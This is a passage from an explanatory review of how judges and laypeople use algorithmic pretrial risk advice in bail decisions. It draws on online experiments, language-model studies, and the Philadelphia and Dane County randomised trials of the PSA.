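Rules already decide some bail cases. New York's 2020 mandatory-release law replaced the judge's forecast with a rule based on the charge alone. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe explicit guidelines for judges as primitive algorithms, and a mandatory-release law fits that description even better. A state could use predicted risk in the same way, releasing everyone below a certain score without a hearing and leaving the remaining cases to judges.

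Automatic release avoids the most serious legal objection to automation, since nobody would lose their liberty without seeing a judge. It would also limit the algorithm to deciding low-risk cases, where Rambachan and Ludwig found some of judges' clearest mistakes. But the gain would be smaller, because most of the improvement in court attendance in Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations came from jailing risky defendants whom judges had released. A rule that only released people would mainly reduce the number in jail.

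The rule would also need exceptions, such as for a defendant with no record who faces a serious violent charge. If prosecutors could request a hearing in such cases, the rule would still decide routine cases. If they requested one in most cases, the tool would in effect be advisory again.

### What would each side have to show?

The relevant comparison for choosing whether an algorithm should advise or decide is between the algorithm alone and a judge who has seen its advice, because the court uses the algorithm either way. Kleinberg and colleagues compared the algorithm with judges who had not seen its advice, so their comparison cannot settle the question.

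Suppose a tool recommends jailing 26 of 100 defendants. The judge releases five of the 26, each with a 45% predicted risk of missing court, and jails five others, each with a 25% predicted risk. If the predictions hold for these ten people, the judge's changes lead to one extra missed court date (5 × 0.45 − 5 × 0.25 = 1). The judge improves on the tool only by knowing enough about the ten to release five who are less likely to miss court than the five jailed. Supporters of advice therefore have to show that people released against the recommendation miss court less often than people jailed against it would have. Researchers again face the selective labels problem, because they can observe whether the first group misses court but not whether the second group would have if released.

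Supporters of advice could also argue, more modestly, that judges may decide better with the tool than without it. Even if they do worse than the tool alone, the value of a hearing before a judge may justify the difference. This argument still requires evidence that advice improves judges' decisions.

Supporters of automation have to show that the tool still outperforms judges who can see its score, including on new defendants and on harms it was not trained to predict. If their main complaint is that judges are inconsistent, they should measure how much judges still differ after receiving advice, because small remaining differences would remove much of the reason for replacing them.

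Researchers can test Green's critique too, by giving people good advice in some cases and bad advice in others and checking whether people follow the good advice more often. If people follow both equally often, requiring a human in the loop offers little protection against a bad tool.

Part of the disagreement would remain no matter what the experiments found. Someone who believes that only an accountable person may take away a defendant's liberty does not have to show that judges forecast well. They can still use evidence to learn how many missed court dates and needless detentions result from following that principle.

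## Do people use risk advice well in experiments?

In an experiment, researchers can show the same defendants to people with and without a tool's advice, then check the predictions against what the defendants did. Most participants are members of the public recruited online. With advice, they tend to predict better than they would alone but worse than the tool, and they are poor at telling which advice to trust.

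### How well do people predict without advice?

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that untrained people could predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and number of adult and juvenile offences. Participants were right 62% of the time about whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

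Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the design had made the task unusually easy. Participants had learned after every answer whether they were right, and the descriptions contained little except the facts that best predict reoffending. Of the people described, 48% had reoffended, so participants did not have to allow for reoffending being rare. Lin and colleagues varied all three conditions and collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people.

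With Dressel and Farid's original cases, they got nearly the same result. People were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it. When the question was instead about arrest for a violent crime, which happened to only 11% of the defendants, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Predicting that nobody would be arrested would have been just as accurate. People were right 83% of the time with feedback and only 60% without it. They overestimated the risk even though the researchers had told them repeatedly how rare such arrests were.

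Feedback therefore seems to help mainly by teaching people how rare the outcome is. This matters for bail because pretrial misconduct is usually much less common than 48% and judges seldom learn how their decisions turned out.

Lin and colleagues tested whether fuller descriptions would help, using records from another risk tool, the LSI-R, which cover education, work, drug use and other matters. Some participants saw the usual five facts and others saw ten more. The extra facts helped a statistical model to rank defendants by risk but barely helped people. In one set of cases, the half of defendants rated riskiest by people with the fuller descriptions included 58% of those who reoffended. A half picked at random would have included 50%, while the LSI-R's riskiest half included 74% and the statistical model's included 80%.

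People can apparently match a formula when someone has already picked out the few facts that matter. Even the fuller descriptions were tidier than a real case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges must also deal with police reports, victims' statements and other material that may be inconsistent or irrelevant.

### How far does advice move people?

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues showed 50 of Dressel and Farid's cases to 103 Americans, most of whom said they had served on a jury. Participants first predicted whether each defendant would commit a crime within two years. They then saw a computer program's prediction, with a note that the program was right about 68% of defendants, and could change their answer. The program was a simple statistical model, about as accurate as COMPAS. In most of its mistakes, it predicted that a defendant would not commit a crime, but the defendant did.

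The advice had little effect. Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%, and 340 of these changes were towards the program's answer. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. Because the answers were yes or no, every change either corrected a mistake or made a new one, and the rise in accuracy implies roughly 230 corrections and 160 new mistakes.

People made few changes partly because their answers already matched the program's 72% of the time. In the remaining 1,458 cases, the accuracy figures imply that the program was right about 64% of the time, but people switched to its answer in only 23%. Researchers call this under-reliance, which means giving advice less weight than it deserves. Over-reliance is the opposite, following advice without checking it against other information. The note about the program's accuracy may have discouraged people from following its advice,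 but judges in Wisconsin also receive warnings about COMPAS.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues expected people to respond more to advice that a defendant would not reoffend, because of the presumption of innocence. People made 260 changes towards predicting no new crime and 130 towards predicting one, and the team concluded that reassuring advice had the stronger effect. But the program gave reassuring advice about roughly two thirds of the defendants, and people disagreed with its reassurances 1,149 times and with its warnings 309 times. By the paper's own counts, the program's advice reduced disagreements over reassurances by 18% and disagreements over warnings by 26%. People who disagreed with the program were therefore, if anything, more willing to accept a warning than a reassurance.

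Advice also affected confidence. People whose first answer matched the program's ended up about one point more confident, on a scale from one to seven, than people whose answer did not. Some of this difference may be because people agreed with the program on easy cases. But agreement is a poor reason for confidence if both are making the same mistake.

### Do feedback and money help?

In a second study, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that feedback had no detectable effect on how people used advice. After each case, they told 100 new participants whether the defendant had reoffended, so that people could see how good the advice was. They also split the participants into five groups of 20 and varied the order of the cases between groups. One group, for example, began with mostly good advice and another with mostly bad advice. The order had no detectable effect either. With groups this small,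 the study could have missed a modest effect, but a judge would never get feedback this quickly or this often.

A third study, with another 100 people, compared five payment schemes. One group gained 20p for each correct prediction and lost 20p for each mistake. For two other groups, one kind of mistake cost 50p and the other 10p. The last two groups earned 10p whenever they gave the same answer as the program. When they gave a different answer, one of these groups gained 50p if right and lost 20p if wrong, while the other gained 20p if right and lost 50p if wrong.

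| Payment | Predictions changed after advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| None (first study) | 7.6% | 61.6% |
| For being right | 7.4% | 59.6% |
| Large penalty for wrongly predicting a crime | 6.0% | 61.1% |
| Large penalty for failing to predict a crime | 8.6% | 58.4% |
| For following advice, large bonus for departing correctly | 13.8% | 61.3% |
| For following advice, large penalty for departing wrongly | 15.5% | 64.5% |

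Only the payments for following the advice made people change their answers more often. The other payments did affect the predictions people made before seeing any advice. People who faced a large penalty for wrongly predicting a crime predicted fewer crimes, and those who faced a large penalty for failing to predict one predicted more. They evidently wanted the money but did not treat the program as a way to earn it, although following it every time would have made them more accurate.

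Under the two payments for following advice, people needed very different levels of confidence before it paid to depart from the program. They had to be more than 43% sure of being right with the large bonus (0.43 × 50p − 0.57 × 20p ≈ 10p) and about 86% sure with the large penalty. Yet both payments had a similar effect on how often people changed their minds, and accuracy rose only with the large penalty. A court could hardly use such a penalty, since a judge with a financial reason to agree with the tool would no longer be an independent check on it.

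### Better than people alone, worse than the tool

Ben Green, the critic of human oversight, ran larger experiments with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), they built a risk tool from the national felony records that Kleinberg and colleagues also used. Its AUC was 0.67, typical of pretrial tools. They then asked 554 people to estimate, to the nearest 10%, the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested if released before trial. Each participant saw 25 defendants. Everyone saw the five facts the tool used, plus the defendant's race and gender, and a randomly chosen group also saw the tool's estimate.

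Participants earned more for better estimates. If p is the estimate and y is 1 for a defendant who broke the terms of release and 0 for one who did not, the score for each prediction is

1 − (p − y)²

A risk estimate of 30% scores 0.91 if the defendant keeps to the terms of release and 0.51 if not. Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* describes a second experiment, in which 1,156 people each made predictions about 40 defendants. It tested several ways of presenting the tool's estimate. One group learned, immediately after each prediction, what the defendant had done.

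| | First experiment: average score | First experiment: false positive rate | Second experiment: average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without advice | 0.756 | 17.7% | 0.750 |
| People with advice | 0.786 | 14.8% | 0.774 |
| People with advice and feedback | – | – | 0.751 |
| Tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% | 0.803 |

Advice closed a little over half of the gap in scores between people and the tool in the first experiment, and a little under half in the second. Only 24% of the people who received advice in the first experiment outscored the tool on the same defendants.

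The human predictions were weak, even though the scores look close together. In the second experiment, 32.3% of the defendants broke the terms of release. Someone who answered "30%" for every defendant would have scored about 0.78, better than the average for people who had the tool's advice. People must have lost more by misjudging the general level of risk, or by guessing erratically, than they gained by distinguishing between defendants.

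Feedback removed nearly all the benefit of advice. A defendant either breaks the terms or does not, and after seeing the first outcome many people began to answer 0% or 100%. The share of predictions that matched the tool's fell from 43% for the first defendant to an average of 26% for the rest. These people misunderstood probability, since one defendant's good behaviour does not show that a 30% estimate was wrong. Their mistake helps explain why feedback affects people so differently across experiments. Feedback can teach people how common an outcome is, as it did for Lin and colleagues' participants, but it can also make their predictions overconfident.

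### Starting from the tool's number

Green and Chen measured the tool's influence on predictions about each defendant as

I = (t − c) / (r − c)

where r is the tool's estimate, c is the average estimate by people without advice, and t is the average by people with it. If people without advice say 30%, the tool says 50% and people with advice say 42%, the influence is 0.6. In the first experiment it averaged 0.61, so people gave the tool's estimate more weight than their own judgement.

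This seems to conflict with how few answers changed in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' study. Part of the explanation is the type of question, because someone who lowers an estimate from 80% to 60% has taken the advice seriously but would still answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question. The order may also matter, since Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while Green and Chen's saw the tool's number alongside the defendant's details.

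People can anchor on a number they see first, starting from it and adjusting too little. Of 156 people who explained how they had used the tool, 79 said they took its estimate as a baseline. Anchoring does the most harm when the advice is wrong. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that incorrect advice about a defendant's guilt made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging for themselves.

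Even with this anchor, Green and Chen's participants on average relied on the tool too little. The ten who said they had simply followed it had the highest average score, and the nine who said they had ignored it had the lowest. These groups are tiny, but this result is expected when the tool predicts better than the person.

### Can people tell good advice from bad?

A person could beat the tool by following it only where it is right. Green and Chen found little sign that people can do this. In the first experiment, participants' opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how well it had predicted for the defendants they saw, and those who were more confident in their own predictions tended to do worse. Judging the tool was hard because nobody told participants what the defendants had done, but in the second experiment, people who were told were no better at it.

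The second experiment also tested whether people relied more on the predictions that turned out to be more accurate. They did not under any of the five ways of presenting advice about defendants, and under three they relied less on the more accurate predictions. Luck affects whether a single prediction turns out to be accurate, so even a careful person could not have matched their reliance closely to accuracy. Luck could therefore hide a tendency to rely more on better predictions, but luck alone would not make people appear to rely less on them.

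Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also found that participants departed from the program's advice more often for defendants with middling COMPAS scores, where a yes-or-no prediction is least certain. Participants could not see those scores. This sensible pattern is another hopeful sign, but it may only mean that some defendants are hard for both people and formulas to predict.

These results support Green's argument that a person is weak protection against a bad tool. They also show that both kinds of misplaced trust can occur together, since someone may give a tool too little weight overall and still repeat some of its mistakes.

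Officials can also appear to rely too heavily on a tool. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia who assess prisoners with a tool called RisCanvi disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. The low rate of disagreement suggests that few officials challenge the high ratings, but it does not prove over-reliance, since most ratings may be low and correct.

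### The defendant's race

Green and Chen's tool did not use race, but people responded to its advice differently for Black and white defendants. In the first experiment, when the tool's estimate was higher than the estimate people made without advice, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When the tool's estimate was lower, its influence was almost the same for both groups.

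This difference was small in practice. Where the tool pointed upwards, it raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones. That gap was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was when the researchers analysed each prediction separately. The second experiment found a difference in the same direction however the advice was presented. When people saw only the tool's number, its influence in raising estimates was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones.

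People also adjusted the tool's estimates differently for Black and white defendants. They went above the estimate in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants, and below it in 29% and 37%, respectively. Race did not explain these departures once the researchers accounted for other facts. People raised the estimate for defendants with more arrests, convictions or missed court dates, which Black defendants had more of on average. The tool had already taken these facts into account, so people were counting them twice.

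Advice still improved predictions for both groups, closing about the same share of the gap between people and the tool for each. With advice, the false positive rate was 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants. Some difference is likely whenever base rates differ, as they did here, but double counting adds an error that the tool did not make, and a court would miss that error if it tested only the tool for fairness.

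### Is bail unusual?

People show the same pattern in many other tasks. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The pooled results are separate evidence from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' study and Green and Chen's two experiments, which came out too early to be included.

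The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), as judges do at a bail hearing.

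The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team tested both situations with the same experimental design. The AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI. The AI was also right 73% of the time at identifying birds, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help.

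Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If judges predict less well than the tool, as Kleinberg and colleagues concluded, the hotel reviews are a closer parallel than the bird-watchers, whom supporters of advice hope judges will resemble. In that case, advice would improve judges' predictions, but not to the tool's level.

This is a reasonable expectation for courts but not a firm prediction, because results varied greatly between experiments and the participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers. In nearly all the experiments, the person and the AI each considered the whole problem, and the person made the final choice. Very few experiments divided the work according to what each did best.

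### Experiments with judges and language models

Judges have taken part in some experiments too. *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020) tested whether risk information makes judges treat poor defendants more harshly. Each judge sentenced one imaginary drug offender. The researchers randomly varied whether the offender was poor or affluent and whether the judge saw a risk assessment, according to Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice*. The assessment led to harsher sentences for the poor offender but not for the affluent one.

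Like the race results, this suggests that the same advice can have different effects depending on whom it describes. However, the experiment used a single invented case, which concerned sentencing rather than bail. It shows that risk information can change judges' decisions, but not whether it improves them, because the case had no real outcome.

A much larger experiment with sitting judges tested a language model. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course. The JudgeGPT training made judges use the assistant about four times as much as the general course did. The researchers estimate that, in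 a district with the median share of judges who had both the tool and the training, courts resolved 6.3% more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly.

Judges used JudgeGPT mainly for legal research and writing, and it did not estimate defendants' risk. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that judges asked it to evaluate a decision or produce its own reasoning in only about a fifth of their requests. The experiment is good evidence that judges will use an AI assistant if someone teaches them how, but it does not test whether they can tell a good forecast from a bad one. A low appeal rate is also only a rough sign of a good decision.

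Other researchers have asked language models to decide cases themselves. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the law in every case, while judges given the same problem in an earlier experiment followed it 52% of the time. *Judge AI* (2026) gave an older model, GPT-4o, a case from an experiment with 31 American federal judges, and the model also followed the law more closely than the judges did. Its decisions were similar to those of law students, and the researchers say most people would not consider those students qualified to be judges.

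These results are relevant to whether a machine could replace a judge on a question of law. But a bail decision depends mostly on a forecast, and a model that applies a statute correctly may still be wrong about who will return to court. Neither experiment gave a judge the model's answer as advice.

### What laypeople cannot show about judges

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose not to recruit judges because judges differ in their experience of risk tools, the cases they usually hear and the attitudes of their local courts. The team worried that these differences would distort the comparison, but random assignment evens them out on average if there are enough judges. Because the participants were laypeople, the study doesn't show whether years on the bench would make someone better at using advice or more stubborn about ignoring it.

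A more basic problem is that the descriptions of defendants leave out facts that a judge might know. In Green and Chen's experiments, people saw the facts that the tool had used and almost nothing else. They could outperform the tool only by interpreting those facts better than a formula that researchers had fitted to thousands of cases. Their failure to do so is weak evidence about how judges use information from outside the file.

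Most of these experiments also ask people for predictions, while a judge has to use predictions to make a decision. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, warn that a risk score may make people care more about reducing risk and less about other aims, such as a defendant's liberty. Better predictions might then lead to worse decisions. According to a talk summary, NeurIPS's *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, participants in their experiments did become more averse to risk when they saw a tool's assessments. Judges may respond differently, since weighing liberty against risk is part of their job.

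Finally, participants in online experiments read the advice because it is on the screen and part of the task, whereas a judge can leave it unread. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of criminal courts in Pennsylvania, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the recommendations of a sentencing risk tool that the state had introduced in 2020. Distrust of algorithms could not fully explain this, because even strong supporters of risk assessment ignored them. Researchers can study this behaviour only in judges with real caseloads, so they have also run trials in working courts.

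## What did randomised trials with real judges find?

In Philadelphia in 1981, and in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019, researchers randomly chose which real bail cases would come with risk-based advice. In both places the advice changed some decisions. The Dane County researchers also found that defendants missed court and committed new crimes about as often whether or not the official had seen the advice.

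### Philadelphia

The criminologists John Goldkamp and Michael Gottfredson ran the Philadelphia experiment with 16 judges. Half received guidelines based on each defendant's predicted risk of failure if released, and the other half decided cases as before. The researchers compared 1,920 cases and found that the judges with guidelines changed whom they released.

Kleinberg and colleagues took the change as a sign that the judges had room to improve, since judges already deciding as well as they could would have ignored the guidelines. But the change alone does not show that their decisions got better.

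The experiment also had a small sample despite covering 1,920 cases, because Goldkamp and Gottfredson assigned judges, not cases, to the two groups. They were comparing eight judges with eight others. If two unusually strict judges had landed in the same group by chance, the groups' decisions would have differed even without any guidelines.

### How the Dane County trial worked

The Dane County trial avoided that problem by randomising cases, but nearly all of them came before the same person. Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran it with the county to test the PSA. First hearings there take place before officials called court commissioners, whom the research papers call judges. One of them, Jason Hanson, heard the "overwhelming majority" of the cases, according to Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. (DMF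 stands for decision-making framework, the local policy that turns PSA scores into a recommendation.)

A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. Court staff calculated the PSA for every defendant but printed it for the hearing only if the case number was even. They did this for 30 months. The main published analyses use the first year's cases, with a year of follow-up. Of the 2,262 arrests in the first year, the analyses include only each person's first, which leaves 1,891 cases.

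The printout showed the three scores, the recommendation, and the criminal record they were based on. The prosecutor and the public defender got copies too, usually minutes before the session began. The commissioner dealt with 20 to 40 people in an afternoon, spending three to seven minutes on each.

Hanson told the researchers that he looked first at the failure-to-appear score and any recent missed court dates, then at whether the defendant had a pending case, and then at the new-arrest score. He paid less attention to the recommendation because he suspected it came from a debate about community standards that people may not have had time to prepare for. The share of his decisions that matched the recommendation therefore only roughly measures how much he used the printout.

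His main choice was between a signature bond, which released the defendant on a promise to return, and cash bail. Wisconsin law has a procedure for holding someone without bail, but local officials found it too burdensome to use, so a defendant who could raise the cash went home.

The advice could sway the decision in a close case. PBS Wisconsin described a hearing before another official where the prosecutor wanted $300 in cash from a man with three pending cases and a missed court date. The official called it a close call and ordered a signature bond, in line with the PSA.

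Hanson liked the tool and believed it improved his decisions. When the researchers asked, he said he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, crime or time in jail.

### Did decisions and outcomes change?

In the first year's data, the commissioner ordered 705 signature bonds in each half of the trial. The percentages below come from the counts that Imai and colleagues published, and the 95% intervals come from a simple calculation on those counts.

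| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% | −0.4 (−4.3 to 3.5) |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% | 0.5 (−3.6 to 4.6) |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% | −0.7 (−4.7 to 3.4) |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% | 1.1 (−1.0 to 3.2) |

Although the totals were similar, some individual decisions shifted. Using a slightly updated version of the same data, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared each decision with the PSA's recommendation, whether or not the commissioner had seen it. His decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when he had not seen it and 75.5% when he had. The difference of 5.6 points has a standard error of 2.0 points and a 95% interval of roughly 1.7 to 9.5 points.

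The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations more often when he had the printout. He ordered cash bail in 52% of the cases where the PSA recommended it, compared with 43% without the printout. Where the PSA recommended a signature bond, he ordered cash bail in 11% of cases with the printout and 15% without it. These differences offset each other, so his overall rate of cash bail was about the same.

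The Lab's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covers the whole trial, with two years of follow-up. According to its summary, the results followed the same pattern. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, for example, the share who got signature bonds fell from 58% to 45% when the commissioner had the PSA, and most of the difference went to cash bail of $500 or less. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

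Greiner and colleagues found a more encouraging result in the first year's data. The type and amount of bail varied less from case to case when the commissioner had the PSA, a change they called strong. People who object to judges mainly for being inconsistent might count this as a benefit, even without a fall in misconduct. It would matter more if decisions also varied less between officials, but a trial with one main decision-maker can hardly test that.

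### Did the PSA help him tell defendants apart?

An average effect near zero could hide a useful one, if the PSA led to more bail for people whom bail would restrain and less for everyone else. To look for this, Imai and colleagues sorted defendants by how they would behave under each decision. For missed court dates, the groups are:

| Group | With a signature bond | With cash bail |
|---|---|---|
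| Safe | Returns to court | Returns to court |
| Preventable | Misses court | Returns to court |
| Risky | Misses court | Misses court |

They assumed that nobody belongs to a fourth group of people who would misbehave only if the court demanded cash. The assumption could be wrong if the strain of raising bail money pushes some people into crime.

A helpful tool should increase cash bail for preventable defendants and reduce it for safe ones. Each defendant receives only one decision, though, so nobody can see who belongs to which group. Imai and colleagues instead estimated how common each group is among people with the same recorded facts, x:

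safe = Pr(returns | signature bond, x)

risky = Pr(misses court | cash bail, x)

preventable = Pr(misses court | signature bond, x) − Pr(misses court | cash bail, x)

Suppose that among people with a certain record, 30% of those on signature bonds and 20% of those on cash bail miss court. Then 70% are safe, 20% are risky and the remaining 10% are preventable.

The PSA's effect on preventable defendants is the average change in the rate of cash bail, with more weight on the kinds of record where such defendants are common. For example, defendants might fall into two equal groups by record. In the first group, 10% are preventable, and the PSA does not change decisions. In the second, 30% are preventable, and the PSA raises the rate of cash bail by 8 points. The effect on preventable defendants is then (10 × 0 + 30 × 8) / 40, or 6 points.

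The method works only if, among people with the same record, the commissioner's choice of bond is unrelated to their risk. This is doubtful because he sometimes heard about a defendant's job and family, which are not in the data. Imai and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming he had some information about risk that was missing from the data. Most results barely changed, but those for women became much less certain.

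In their analysis, the researchers split cash bail at $1,000 into small and large, which divides the preventable group in two. They estimated that, whatever the judge decided, 67% of defendants would return to court and 20% would not. Another 6% would return if given small bail, and the remaining 7% would return only if given large bail. The PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions about any of these groups, or about the matching groups for new crime.

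The findings by sex were more suggestive. With the PSA, women seemed to get more lenient decisions in every group, so it did not seem to help the commissioner tell risky women from safe ones. In the raw counts, the share of women given signature bonds rose from 79% to 84%. But the first year's data include only 400 women, and the 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 12. For men, the PSA may have led to harsher decisions about those who would commit a violent crime if released on a signature bond, with little effect on safe men. A risk tool should make this distinction, but the effects were small.

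Imai and colleagues count decisions as fair if defendants in the same group are treated alike regardless of sex or race. Even without the PSA, the commissioner was more likely to demand cash from men than from women in the same group, and the PSA seemed to widen this gap. The increase was statistically significant for violent crime, the rarest outcome, among defendants who were not safe. The PSA had no significant effect on the gap between white and non-white men. With so many comparisons by sex, race, age and outcome, a few striking results are likely to appear by chance. There is no mention of a difference by sex in the final report's summary.

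### Did he make fewer mistakes?

Ben-Michael and colleagues used a simpler standard that does not assume the file contains everything the commissioner knew. They counted a decision as correct if it suited how the defendant would behave on a signature bond. A false negative, the only one of the two errors that can be observed, is a signature bond for someone who then commits misconduct. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it.

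Random assignment gets around the missing information. Imagine 1,000 cases in each half of a trial:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no misconduct | 600 | 610 |
| Signature bond, misconduct | 150 | 140 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |

Random assignment should give both halves about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. The half with the tool has ten more of these people on signature bonds, so it must have ten fewer of them on cash bail, which means ten fewer false positives. It also has ten fewer false negatives, making 20 fewer mistakes in all, although the total number of false positives in each half is unknown.

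Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the commissioner's mistakes on missed court dates, new crime or violent crime. If we apply the same arithmetic to Imai and colleagues' published counts for new crime, mistakes fell by 1.7 points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 9.0 to a rise of 5.5. Ben-Michael and colleagues also adjusted for defendants' records, which can narrow such intervals, and they describe their estimates as relatively precise. Even so, the first year's data are more useful for judging whether the PSA changed his accuracy greatly than whether it improved it slightly.

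Both teams also assumed that the PSA could affect a defendant's behaviour only through the commissioner's bail decision. The county's procedures make this questionable. Greiner and colleagues report that when the commissioner referred someone for supervision, the pretrial office usually set the level by the PSA's recommendation if the case was in the PSA group, and by its own judgement if not. Two people with the same bond could therefore have been supervised differently because of the PSA. This does not undermine the simple comparison of outcomes between the two groups, which includes every effect of the PSA, but it makes it harder to draw conclusions about how well the commissioner judged risk.

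### Would the PSA have done better alone?

No court let the PSA decide, but staff had calculated it for every case, so researchers know what it would have recommended. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on the published version of Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper, points out that a formula, unlike a human decision-maker, can be rerun on old cases. The selective labels problem again makes it difficult to evaluate what would have happened if the PSA had decided.

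The commissioner decided 943 cases without the PSA, and he and the PSA disagreed about 284 of them. In 195, he ordered a signature bond and the PSA would have demanded cash, so we know what the defendants did. In the other 89, he demanded cash and the PSA would have ordered a signature bond, so nobody knows how the defendants would have behaved on one. Suppose 15 of the 195 committed a violent crime. Following the PSA would have corrected 15 mistakes and added 180, a net increase of 165. At best, all of the 89 would have behaved well, and the PSA would have corrected 89 mistakes. At worst, all of them would have committed a violent crime, and it would have added 89. The PSA alone would therefore have made between 76 and 254 more mistakes than the commissioner.

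Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated such ranges from the real outcomes and narrowed them by combining both halves of the trial. The PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the commissioner, especially for non-white defendants, without clearly reducing false negatives. For violent crime, it would also have produced significantly more mistakes in total.

The verdict depends on how bad each mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues scored each way of deciding as

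R = false negatives + ℓ × false positives

where ℓ is the harm of needless cash bail relative to the harm of the misconduct. For missed court dates, the commissioner was clearly better than the PSA if ℓ was at least 1.63, meaning that one needless bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed court date. For violent crime the figure was 0.35. Below these values the data could not separate the two. They found no value between 0.01 and 100 at which the PSA was clearly better.

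This result and Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that their algorithm beat New York's judges rest on different comparisons. Kleinberg and colleagues held the release rate fixed and asked whether the algorithm or the judges ranked defendants better. In Dane County, following the PSA's recommendations would have meant demanding cash bail in 36% of cases, while the commissioner demanded it in about 25%. Demanding cash bail more often usually produces more false positives, however well the defendants are ranked. The county's policy set the threshold for recommending cash bail, so the result is stronger evidence against the recommendations than against the scores.

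Judging the PSA by new violent crime alone puts it at a particular disadvantage. Only about 5% of defendants were involved in such crime, so nearly every bail order counts as a mistake by that standard, even one the PSA recommended because the defendant was likely to miss court. Judging a recommendation with several aims by one outcome at a time is a form of omitted payoff bias, this time against the PSA.

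Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between a signature bond and cash bail. It too was harsher than the commissioner and made more mistakes. Llama 3 had not been trained on the outcomes of bail cases, so this result doesn't show how well a model like Kleinberg and colleagues' would do. Much stronger language models have also appeared since.

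### Why did so little change?

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations and call both guesses. The first is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, those with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. If this explanation is right, even a commissioner who followed the tool closely would have gained little.

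The other explanation is that bail itself did little. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under a lenient bail decision but not under a stricter one. In the first year's data, a quarter of the people with cash bail missed a court date, compared with 31% of those on signature bonds. In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, jailing a defendant always prevented a missed court date.

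Any benefit would be very hard to detect if the PSA changed few decisions and bail had little effect on behaviour. For example, if the PSA changed six decisions in every 100, and bail affected the behaviour of 5% of the people concerned, the PSA would alter the outcome for about three defendants in every 1,000. That effect is far too small to detect in the first year's data, where the intervals for missed court dates extend about four percentage points on either side of the estimate.

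A third possibility is that the trial understated the tool's effect. Hanson said that as he grew used to the PSA, he got better at guessing parts of it in cases where he had no printout. If he applied what he had learned to those cases, the two groups would have become more alike. He could not be sure of his guesses, because the staff who calculated the scores had searched more records than he could. A trial that randomised judges, as in Philadelphia, would avoid this problem but would need many more judges.

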